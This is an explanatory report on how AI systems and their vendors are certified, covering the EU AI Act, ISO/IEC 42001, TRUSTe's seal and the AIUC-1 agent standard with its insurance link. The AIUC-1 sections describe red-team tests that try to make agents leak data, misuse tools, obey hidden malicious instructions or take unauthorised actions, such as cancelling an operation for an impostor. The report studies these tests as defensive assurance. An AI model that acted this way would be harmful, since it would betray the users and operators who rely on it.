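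Members write the specifications in working groups that any member can join. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft will therefore help define the criteria for products like their own, and Appia's recruitment pitch describes early participation as "the chance to influence the criteria". Just Security's article, which does not discuss Appia, warns that companies in standards groups have an incentive to keep specifications loose, and that people harmed by an AI system may not know that its provider wrote the standard for judging their case.

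One defence is that the Linux Foundation is a neutral host. The trade article *Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework* suggests that any of the large vendors, acting alone, would probably have written a self-interested framework. A neutral host makes it harder for one company to set criteria that disadvantage its rivals, but offers less protection when all the developers want the same requirement to be weak. The mix of members may help more in that case. Siemens and Mastercard buy AI as well as sell products that contain it, and Armilla could lose money if a lenient specification made bad risks look good. Assessors have conflicting interests, because strict criteria make their work more valuable but easy ones may bring in more clients. None of the 13 members represents patients, employees or other people who are subject to AI decisions.

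Appia also has an advantage over the realistic alternative, which is for each company to define compliance for itself. Just Security notes that the European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for the standards that the EU's AI Act relies on, and that providers have been working out their own definitions in the meantime. A public specification from 13 companies is easier to criticise than 13 private ones. It would also make results easier to compare, though the shared criterion could still be too weak. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly recommends accepting a separate offer of shared standard-setting that AI companies made to heads of government, on condition that governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable.

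The objection is a good reason to distrust Appia's specifications until outsiders have examined them, but not to reject the project. Just Security proposes a useful test, which is whether a regulator can use the rule to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. A specification that told vendors to "set an appropriate handover rate" would fail this test, while one that named a rate and a way to measure it would pass, and outsiders could then argue about whether the rate was high enough.

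### A prototype from Carnegie Mellon

Even with good criteria, assessors need a procedure that different people can follow in the same way. Kim and colleagues built one in four parts. A responsibility matrix sets out how far leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities the system affects should each be involved at every stage of its life, from the decision to build it to monitoring after release. An interview protocol supplies questions for each group. The assessor then collects data, code and documents and uses a maturity matrix to grade the system against good practice. The last part is a template for reporting an opinion and recommendations based on the grades.

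The maturity matrix covers 41 topics, such as technical feasibility, data collection and monitoring. The assessor grades each one twice, once for the process the team followed and once for the outcome, as Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading. The overall rating depends on the weakest of these 82 grades:

- If the assessor lacks the access to grade something, the system receives a 1.
- If access is adequate but any grade is Lagging, it receives a 2.
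- If the lowest grade is Basic, it receives a 3.
- If every grade is Intermediate or better, it receives a 4.

This rule stops a vendor from offsetting a missing emergency plan with excellent paperwork. It also gives a system with one Lagging grade the same 2 as a system with 82 Lagging grades, so buyers need the detailed grades too. A 1 means only that the assessor could not see enough to judge quality, so a buyer who treated the ratings as a simple scale might wrongly conclude that a 1 is worse than a 2.

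Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents that a large private firm had already taken out of service. Based on interviews with four employees, they traced its failure to an early stage, when business leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI despite little evidence that the project was technically feasible. Nobody had consulted the intended users properly, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The other system, still in testing at a public agency, helped allocate housing assistance. Among the seven people interviewed there, an end-user said there was no way to get concrete information about the model's effects. A test of the tagging tool's accuracy would probably have missed its early problems, which supports examining process as well as outcomes.

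The team also showed the procedure to six experts in AI assurance, audit or governance. Most considered it sound, and one said it promotes "a mutual understanding of what good looks like". Three warned that mistakes could arise from assessors' skills or from inconsistent judgements. The wording of the matrix gives some grounds for this concern. On one topic, it rates a system that fits "some" existing best practices as Basic and one that fits "most" as Intermediate, and two careful assessors could easily disagree about which word applies. The same three experts pointed out that the stages would need changing for companies that use someone else's model, as the hospital's vendor does. One of them could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

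These early tests show that the interviews can uncover real problems, but they provide no evidence that the ratings are comparable. The team did not collect the systems' data, performance records or documentation, so it could not properly test the outcome half of the matrix. The prototype's rules would require an assessor without that material to give a 1. The team also did not have a second team grade the same systems independently, which would have tested consistency directly. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance, sponsored the Carnegie Mellon centre that helped fund the work. Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their evidence exploratory.

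### What the public would need to read

The prototype's report template is a good starting point for a public summary. It has spaces for the date of the review, the roles of the people interviewed, the material examined, a rating for each stage and the steps needed to improve. A buyer who wanted to compare two systems would need some further facts, above all the exact version, the test conditions and the pass marks. A public entry for the invented booking agent might look like this:

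| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Agent version 4.2 and the exact version of the model underneath |
| Scope | Phone calls in English and Spanish, identity check and calendar; night-time handovers not examined |
| Criteria | Title and edition of the standard, with any requirement left out |
| Method | 2,000 simulated calls, 200 of them emergencies, one attempt each |
| Results | All calls 98% (pass mark 97%); emergencies 99% (pass mark 99%) |
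| Reused evidence | Developer's test of emergency recognition, typed English only |
| Assessor | Name, accreditor, who paid, and other work for the vendor |
| Depth | Assurance level, with the records and staff the assessor could reach |
| Open findings | Faults not yet fixed, with a deadline for each |
| Validity | Expiry date, and the changes that end the certificate early |

Patients would need only a sentence or two of this. The vendor can reasonably keep some details private. Publishing the test calls would let other vendors train their agents on them, and a full description of an unfixed security fault would help attackers. The entry should still mention that the assessor withheld something and why.

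A register of these entries could also show a vendor's record across assessments, which no single summary can. It should keep expired and withdrawn certificates visible so that buyers can see whether a vendor has lost one. It should also record each application before the assessor starts work. Otherwise a vendor could fail with one assessor, pass with another and publish only the pass. Vendors may resist this, and under a voluntary scheme some would not take part, to avoid a public failure. Kim and colleagues recommend research into whether regularly publishing assurance reports puts useful pressure on companies, partly because they worry that companies will otherwise go through an assessment for show.

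If applications were on record, anyone could calculate each certifier's pass rate. In the earlier example, the strict certifier passes 61 of every 100 agents and the lenient one passes 81. That gap would give an accreditor a reason to send both certifiers the same faulty agent, but it would not prove that the lenient certifier is careless, since it might attract better vendors.

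## What does certification of a company or an AI system prove?

A vendor of AI booking agents can obtain a certificate for its company, its agent, or both. The two certificates can look similar on a sales page. A company certificate shows that the vendor follows certain procedures, while a system certificate shows that the agent met certain requirements when it was examined. In the EU, the vendor may do that examination itself, because the law will let many companies assess their own high-risk systems.

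### Certifying the company

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", which means the policies, responsibilities and routines through which a company runs its AI work, not a piece of software. The company must decide which activities the management system covers, assess the risks of its AI and its possible effects on people, act on what it finds, and check through internal audits and management reviews that the management system works. An annex lists controls on matters such as data quality, event logs and information for users. A company can leave out some controls if it justifies doing so, so two certified companies may have different controls.

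Certifiers follow a three-year cycle set by ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. In stage 1 the auditor reads the vendor's documents and judges whether the vendor is ready for a full audit. In stage 2 the auditor interviews staff and samples records to check whether they do what the documents describe. For example, the auditor might confirm in stage 1 that the vendor has a deadline for investigating failed handovers, and check in stage 2 whether staff meet it. The vendor must correct serious shortcomings before it gets the certificate, but for minor ones it needs only an acceptable plan to correct them. The certifier then returns for a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year and repeats the full audit before the three years end.

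ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers. An experienced information security auditor may know little about machine learning, so certifiers must show that their audit teams understand AI technologies and their risks, and must allow enough audit time for the size and complexity of the company's AI work. The number of certifiers is growing. O'Bannon (2026), in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, reported in July that Aprio, an American accounting and advisory firm, had become one. But even a more competent certifier audits procedures, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds no test that the company's AI must pass.

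A certified company can therefore ship an unsafe system without breaking any rule of the standard. Suppose the vendor's risk register lists missed emergencies, names a manager responsible for them and requires a monthly test. The manager runs the tests and files the results, and the auditor finds everything in order. But all the test calls are in English, and the agent often fails to recognise chest pain when callers describe it in Spanish. A good auditor might ask about other languages, but ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a vendor that knew about the problem could record it, accept it and keep its certificate. The certificate might not cover the booking agent if the vendor limited its scope to another department.

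In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) describes a similar case, a company with excellent governance documents and a biased hiring model, and argues that a management system audit "will not catch that". That is slightly too strong, since an auditor who samples the company's bias tests could find the problem by chance. Brown's firm also sells the technical audits that the essay recommends. The basic point is still right, and Brown does not dismiss ISO/IEC 42001. A certified vendor at least has someone whose job is to read complaints, so it may discover a fault sooner than a company where nobody has that job.

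### Certifying the system

TÜV Austria, an inspection and certification company, certifies individual AI systems under a scheme called TRUSTED AI. It developed the scheme with a software research centre and Johannes Kepler University in Linz, its partners in a joint venture named TRUSTIFAI. APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release from the venture, says that assessors examine technical performance, robustness, reliability, secure software development, data protection and responsible use. They check whether the system can be shown to have the quality that its defined use requires. The certificate covers only that use. If the vendor defined the use as booking appointments in English, the certificate would not cover calls in Spanish.

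This is much closer to what the hospital wants to know, but a test result has its own limits. Suppose an assessor places 500 simulated emergency calls and the agent hands over every one. The agent's true failure rate is probably not zero, and the assessor can be 95% confident only that it is below about 0.6%. If the hospital receives ten emergency calls a day, or 3,650 a year, a perfect test result is consistent with as many as 22 missed emergencies a year. Reducing that figure to two would take about ten times as many test calls. The calculation also assumes that the simulated calls are like the hospital's real ones.

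Other marks for AI systems cover different properties. IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* describes a programme, run by a large professional body for engineers, that is based on four areas: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An agent could do well in all four and still miss 5% of heart attacks, if it missed them equally often in every group of callers and the vendor was open about it. IEEE also certifies professionals under the CertifAIEd name, so a hospital that sees it in a brochure should check whether it refers to the agent or to someone on the vendor's staff.

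A harder problem for system certificates is the shortage of agreed criteria. Brown points out that nobody can audit the claim that a system is "fair". An auditor could check a narrower claim, such as that selection rates for different groups, measured in a stated way, stay within a stated tolerance. Brown would bring such claims under ISAE 3000, an accountants' standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information. It requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The practitioner can then give "reasonable assurance", which is a positive opinion on the claim, or the weaker "limited assurance", which reports only whether the practitioner found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong.

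The EU's audits of very large online platforms drew on ISAE 3000, a choice Brown lobbied for and considers vindicated. But while large accounting firms could check whether a platform had followed its risk procedures, there were hardly any criteria for judging how its algorithms behaved, so each firm had to write its own. A better reporting standard would not have provided those criteria.

Company and system certificates each cover what the other misses, so some experts want to combine them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (2024) summarises a report that calls for joint certifications with features of both, especially for generative AI. AIUC-1, an insurance-linked certification standard for AI agents, is one attempt to combine the two.

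### Who assesses high-risk systems in the EU?

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk AI system can be sold. It places the duty on the "provider", the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. Some providers must involve a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out which providers need one, and a 2026 amendment revised the rules for regulated products.

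| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, where such standards are missing or the provider applied only part of them | A notified body |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice | The provider |
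| AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, which may be a notified body |

For the systems in the third row, which include tools for screening job applicants and scoring borrowers, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documents. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, this is first-party work. A buyer can tell whether a notified body took part, because its identification number must then follow the mark. Besides reading documents, a notified body can ask for access to the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it.

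The booking agent shows how much can depend on the provider's description of its product. An agent that only schedules appointments would probably not count as high-risk. If the vendor intended it to sort callers by medical urgency, it could fall under essential services, which include emergency triage, and the vendor would assess it itself. If the same function made the agent a medical device, medical device law would apply, which requires a notified body for many devices. Michael Weberberger, who runs TRUSTIFAI, says in the press release that trust in AI comes from verifiable evidence and not from self-assessment. He has a commercial interest in selling certificates, but lawmakers evidently also saw a risk in self-assessment, since they empowered the Commission to require notified bodies for the third row later. The Commission must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and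 whether enough notified bodies exist.

### What a harmonised standard does

The Act sets general requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the detail to standards. The European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman that it asks one or more of three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write a standard. If satisfied with the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the standard then counts as harmonised. According to the Commission's request for the AI standards, systems that meet a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption. The presumption gives a provider a strong starting position, although an authority can still challenge a system that follows the standard, and providers remain free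 to prove compliance in another way.

For biometric systems, harmonised standards also determine who checks compliance. Every provider needs a notified body until the standards exist, after which a provider that follows them in full can assess itself. Some makers of regulated products have a similar option. Self-assessment is sensible if the standard is so precise that any competent person would reach the same verdict. If the standard is vague, the company will be interpreting it in its own case, with a legal presumption in its favour.

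Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because standards have been slow to arrive. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also cites delays in setting up national authorities. The duties for the high-risk uses in the table's first three rows now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. So no provider has to put a high-risk system through this assessment yet.

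The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. According to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert, it gained harmonised status on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it covers providers' quality management systems and is part of a broader suite. The first standard is therefore again about the company's procedures, and it will not settle how often a system may fail. The drafting process is also under criticism. On 27 November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness from the organisations that draft the standards.

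The 2026 amendments also deal with the shortage of assessors. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can, under certain conditions, assess the AI in them too, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Each applicant must use a new list of codes to specify the types of AI it is competent to assess. Generative AI has its own code, and agents come under "emerging" technologies, so a body that can assess only image classifiers should not end up certifying a booking agent.

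Buyers will need to check whether older systems have been assessed. If a type and model of AI system reaches the EU market before the new rules apply, the provider can keep selling it without an assessment until its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private clinic shopping in 2029 might therefore compare two similar products, only one of which has been assessed, because the other went on sale a few weeks before the rules applied.

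### A scope, a version and a date

A system certificate applies to a particular version of the system, as well as a particular scope and period. This works well for lifts, which rarely change after installation, but the booking agent may change every fortnight. The vendor rewords the agent's instructions to stop it from chatting, connects it to a payment tool, and moves it to a newer model. Any of these changes could affect how the agent handles an emergency, even if the part of the software that deals with emergencies stays the same.

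Small risks from updates add up between one annual visit and the next. If each fortnightly update had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of introducing a serious fault that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such fault after a year would be about 41% (1 − 0.98²⁶). A certificate from a notified body can last up to four years for the stand-alone uses that the Act lists, such as biometrics, and up to five for AI in regulated products. Company certificates are less vulnerable to updates, because the procedures they cover include how the vendor approves updates.

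The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". It exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider specified those changes in advance and documented them in the original assessment. Assessors could apply this idea more widely by approving a list of permitted changes, such as new opening hours, and requiring the vendor to repeat a set of safety tests after each one. If the vendor introduced a new model or tool, the assessor would suspend the certificate until it had retested the agent. The vendor would need a contract that stops the model's developer from replacing the model without notice, and the assessor would have to keep some of the test calls secret.

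### Why certified websites were less trustworthy

A certificate with a clear scope and a current date can still mislead if untrustworthy companies obtain it. In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from the organisation TRUSTe. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than others. For about half a million popular sites, he used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave a different email address to each web form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

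| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the rival BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The pattern held after Edelman controlled for sites' popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail. BBBOnLine's members did better than average, but with only three untrustworthy sites among them, the difference was not statistically significant.

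TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. Neither point rebuts the result, because a certifier can turn away 12% of applicants and still end up with a bad group if bad sites are more likely to apply. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe had never promised to check. TRUSTe's rules did not restrict spyware or the volume of email. One certified site offered "free" gifts, and a tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, whatever TRUSTe's rules covered.

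The riskiest parties are often the most eager to obtain a seal, a problem economists call adverse selection. A site that plans to sell its visitors' details has much more to gain from a seal than a famous retailer does. Edelman shows that a seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. His counts imply the reverse for TRUSTe, whose seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones.

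TRUSTe did little to keep bad sites out. It relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, and some of its rules merely repeated what the law or the credit card networks already required. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Applicants paid up to $7,999 a year, so TRUSTe lost revenue whenever it refused one. Edelman checked old membership lists against current safety ratings and found no untrustworthy sites among the 28 members of January 1998, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members of January 2006 were untrustworthy. The later members could profit from the reputation that earlier ones had built, because visitors were slow to learn that the membership had changed.

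Stricter checks can reduce this problem, as the two certifiers in the earlier example show. Both pass 95% of sound agents, but the strict one passes 10% of failing agents and the lenient one 60%. The lenient certificate becomes a bad sign once vendors of failing agents are more than 1.6 times as likely to apply as vendors of sound ones (95 ÷ 60), while the strict certificate remains a good sign until they are 9.5 times as likely. Surprise inspections and public withdrawals of certificates can also deter vendors of failing agents from applying. Edelman suggests that regulators could publish complaints about certified sites and hold certifiers liable for negligent mistakes, which would give certifiers a financial reason to refuse applicants.

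However, strict requirements can limit how many companies get certified. BBBOnLine required applicants for its privacy certificate to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory complaints record, and evaluated them in detail. It built up a backlog, issued only 631 certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants. Its less demanding Reliability seal attracted about 50,000 members, which Edelman found somewhat less trustworthy than the companies with privacy certificates.

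## How does a certificate tied to insurance work for AI agents?

AIUC-1 combines company and system certification for AI agents and links the result to insurance. Auditors examine the vendor's procedures, testers attack its agent every few months, and vendors that pass can get insurance against some of the agent's mistakes. An American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched the standard in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Goldman that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". He thinks safer agents could get better terms, as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags.

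### Six areas and 51 requirements

AIUC can revise the standard every quarter. It attached the release of 15 July 2026 to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. According to the submission, the standard has 51 requirements in six areas.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
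| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from acting beyond its authorised scope |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful output, and have outsiders test for it |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe use of software tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Write a plan for failures and name the people responsible |
| Society | 2 | Guard against misuse for cyberattacks or weapons |

Each requirement has one or more controls, which are specific practices an auditor can check. Limebear counts 130 controls in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, 65 mandatory and 65 optional. Which controls apply depends on what the agent does. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate and helped shape the requirements for voice agents.

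Some whole requirements are also optional, including flagging high-risk output for human review and letting users pause or redirect the agent, so a vendor could certify its booking agent without either. None of the 51 requirements mentions emergency calls. The vendor draws up its own list of risks, and outside testers check the agent against the serious ones. If the vendor lists missed emergencies, the testers should test the agent with emergency calls, but otherwise they may not. The standard mentions healthcare advice only as an example of something an agent might need to avoid. An agent could therefore correctly refuse to discuss chest pain but fail to direct the caller to emergency help.

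Only six of AIUC-1's requirements call for third-party testing. Most of the others ask for safeguards, plans, policies or records, and the two in the society area let a company "implement or document" its guardrails. Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that a vendor can sometimes meet a requirement in the safety and society areas with documents alone. He advises buyers to look at the specific tests behind those two areas.

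### From gap assessment to certificate

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Limebear, and has four steps:

1. In the gap assessment, the vendor signs a contract, and a first review establishes what its agents do and which safeguards are missing.
2. The vendor then fixes the gaps. AIUC's own team helps with this, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that helped develop the standard.
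3. In the technical evaluation, AIUC attacks the live system. It tries to make the agent invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools or obey malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads.
4. In the certification audit, an outside auditor checks the evidence for the controls. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.

AIUC accredits the auditors itself, so AIUC-1 has no equivalent of a national accreditation body such as UKAS. It first accredited the accounting firm Schellman, and another accounting firm, Sensiba (2026), announced in November that it had been accredited. The British certifier BSI also audits for the scheme. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes this work as covering governance, policies, processes and operational controls, which leaves the attacks to AIUC.

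The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months, and an auditor repeats the full audit every year. Frequent testing is an advantage over an annual audit alone. If each fortnightly update again has a 2% chance of introducing an unnoticed serious fault, the chance of at least one is about 11% over the six updates between two quarterly tests, compared with 41% over a year. The next test will catch the fault only if it covers the behaviour the fault affects.

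Between tests, the vendor must decide which of its updates need formal approval, such as a new model, and test the agent internally before releasing them. AIUC's guidance gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of what needs approval. That threshold would be too coarse for emergencies. If an update cut the booking agent's recognition of emergencies from 99% to 90%, the agent would miss ten times as many, but the change would still be under 10%.

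Quarterly revisions let AIUC respond to new kinds of attack faster than an international standards committee could. They also make certificates harder to compare, because two vendors certified six months apart may have met different requirements. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certificates to its public registry and said this would help companies find providers with "safe, secure, and reliable AI agents". AIUC wrote more cautiously in its submission that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety.

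### An unauthorised refund

AIUC illustrates its method with an agent that tries to pay an unauthorized refund. The relevant requirement is to restrict unsafe tool calls (tool calls are the commands an agent sends to other software). Three of its controls require the vendor to limit the agent to approved tools and check each command before it runs, cap the number or value of transactions, and log every call. A fourth, optional control requires a human to approve sensitive actions.

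Under a separate requirement, outside testers try at least every three months to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. A tester might pose as a patient's relative and ask the booking agent to cancel tomorrow's operation.

As evidence, the vendor shows the auditor its logs and how it has configured the agent's tools and limits. The testers add their findings, including any faults the vendor fixed and the retest results. In AIUC's example, the final report also records the pass mark and the remaining risk, and the company using the agent decides whether that risk is acceptable. AIUC prefers logs of an agent's actions over the model's own account of its reasoning, because that account may not match the steps the model took.

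This evidence is much more specific than a policy that promises safe refunds, but the standard doesn't set the size of the cap. One certified agent might be able to refund $50 without approval and another $5,000. The standard doesn't set the limits for bookings either, so a vendor might reasonably let its agent move a check-up but not cancel an operation. A buyer comparing two certified agents therefore needs the limits and pass marks in their reports as well as the certificates.

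### The ElevenLabs policy

According to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, ElevenLabs said in February 2026 that it had become the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Customers have deployed more than three million voice agents on the ElevenLabs platform, which they use for support, sales and scheduling. To earn the AIUC-1 certificate, ElevenLabs put its agents through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. AIUC based the test scenarios on documented failures of AI systems.

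The policy is backed by traditional insurers and covers financial loss from hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and from data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). A booking agent might cause the first kind of loss by quoting the wrong price for a scan, and the second by reading a patient's details to a stranger. The published descriptions don't mention injuries, such as a missed heart attack.

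Other insurers appear to bear most or all of the risk. Kvist says in the ElevenLabs announcement that "leading insurers" are offering the cover, but does not name them. The announcement also omits terms that determine how much protection the policy gives and at what price: the premium, the payout limit, the share of each loss that the policyholder keeps, and the exclusions. A $100,000 limit, for example, would help with a few pricing errors but would cover little of the loss from a leak of a million medical records.

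It is also unclear who can claim on the policy. Coverager describes it as covering the actions of agents that ElevenLabs's customers deploy. But ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform are only "up to 75%" of the way to certification, so customers evidently need their own certificates. A hospital using the platform may therefore have no cover until it gets its own certificate.

The 75% figure reflects safeguards that customers inherit from the platform. These safeguards helped the Italian property website Immobiliare.it certify a voice agent in four weeks, with less than two hours of engineering time to configure the tests. Reusing evidence this way is safer for shared safeguards, such as encrypted storage, than for the agent's behaviour. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a particular use is properly configured and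 controlled.

### What 5,000 failed attacks can show

ElevenLabs has not said how many of the 5,835 tests its agents failed, although Limebear says that AIUC-1 testing produces pass and fail rates for each category. Even with no failures, the true failure rate could be above zero. Suppose a tester runs 5,000 simulated attacks and none succeeds. If each attack independently has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰⁰. This is below 5% when *p* is above about 3/5,000, or 0.06%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. A rate of 0.06% would still mean 600 failures in a million similar conversations.

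The same calculation works for other numbers of tests. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its AI products had earned the certificate after more than 900 tests, which may be reasonable for a different kind of product. The table shows what each set of tests could prove if every test had been clean.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures allowed per million |
|---|---|---|
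| 5,835 (all of ElevenLabs's tests) | 0.05% | 510 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 900 (KPMG's product) | 0.33% | 3,300 |
| 417 (one ElevenLabs category, if all 14 were the same size) | 0.72% | 7,200 |

The last row matters most to a buyer worried about one kind of failure. A hospital concerned about data leaks learns little from hundreds of attempts to make the agent swear. The large total number of tests makes the evidence on each risk look stronger than it is.

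Even these bounds are too favourable, because simulated attacks are rarely independent. Testers often take one trick and vary the wording. Suppose the 5,000 attacks consisted of 50 tricks with 100 versions each, and an agent that resisted one version of a trick always resisted the other 99. The tester would in effect have run only 50 tests, and the upper bound would be about 6%, a hundred times higher. When the results are only partly correlated, statisticians estimate the effective number of tests by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of versions of each trick and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 100 versions and a correlation of only 0.1, the 5,000 attacks are equivalent to about 460 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.65%.

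The tests may not resemble real use, so an agent's failure rate in use could be higher or lower than in testing. Most callers are not attacking the agent, so it might fail less often in ordinary conversations than under attack. But ordinary callers can also cause failures that no attack would reveal. If a real attacker finds a new trick that works, others can repeat it thousands of times. A failure rate measured on old tricks will not predict how often the agent fails then. AIUC's scenarios start from documented failures, so they are better at showing that an agent resists known attacks than at predicting how it will handle new ones.

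Suppose an agent fails 40 of 5,000 attacks, the vendor fixes those faults, and the agent passes all 5,000 on a retest. The agent is now safer, but the retest doesn't support the 0.06% bound, because the vendor knew which attacks were coming. The tester would need 5,000 new attacks to support it.

The tests are still useful. They can find faults before criminals do, and repeating them can show whether an update has made an agent worse. They also give an insurer more information than a questionnaire would. But the number of tests, however large, doesn't measure how often an agent fails, so buyers should ask for the number of failures, the number of separate tricks and the results for each category.

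### The accountants' arrangement

In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The two organizations describe the result as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The review combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

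SOC 2 is a common report on a service company's controls over its information systems. A licensed accountant examines them using criteria from the AICPA and gives an opinion. According to Control Institute's *Attestation Standards*, the opinion covers only the controls in scope and a stated period. The report is not a certificate, and it doesn't guarantee that the company has no security problems.

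A SOC 2 report on the booking vendor might show the hospital that access to call recordings was properly restricted from January to June, but not whether the agent could be tricked into reading a patient's details to a stranger. AIUC's attacks are meant to find that kind of failure, so SOC 2 and AIUC-1 complement each other fairly well. Limebear says AIUC-1 deliberately avoids repeating the work behind SOC 2, and accounting firms such as Schellman and Sensiba already have a role in both.

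The two assessments support different conclusions, even when combined. An accountant's opinion covers a past period of months, while an attack test measures the agent on the day of the test. If the opinion covers January to June and AIUC tests a new version in September, the hospital has evidence about two different versions of the agent. It should check the versions and dates, and whether the accountant gives an opinion on the test results or only on the controls around them. It should also note which edition of each set of criteria was used. AIUC-1 can change every quarter, and later in October the AICPA opened a consultation on changing the SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

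The partnership also gives AIUC-1 the support of an established profession. Zeltser had pointed out that AIUC was relying on its own authority in calling it a "standard". Accountants could also reduce AIUC's conflict of interest, but only if their role extended to the attacks and the decision to certify. AIUC kept both under the model it described in July.

### Does AIUC lose money when a certified agent fails?

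AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. A vendor that fails may buy neither the certificate nor the insurance, so AIUC has a reason to pass it. AIUC also helps vendors fix gaps, which creates another conflict because its testers then judge work that their colleagues advised on.

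Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is awkward for AIUC because TBPN Digest reports that AIUC modelled its standard partly on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would have to pay claims for losses caused by the agents it certifies. If so, AIUC would differ from a rating agency, which doesn't have to repay investors when a bond it was paid to rate turns out to be bad.

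The strength of this reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. In an invented example, AIUC would earn $50,000 by certifying and insuring a weak agent that has a 5% chance of causing a $2 million insured loss that year. The expected loss is $100,000. If AIUC bears all of it, AIUC loses $50,000 on average by passing the agent and should refuse. If AIUC bears a tenth, its expected loss is $10,000 and it gains $40,000 on average. On these figures, AIUC has to bear more than half of the loss before its insurance business gives it a reason to be strict.

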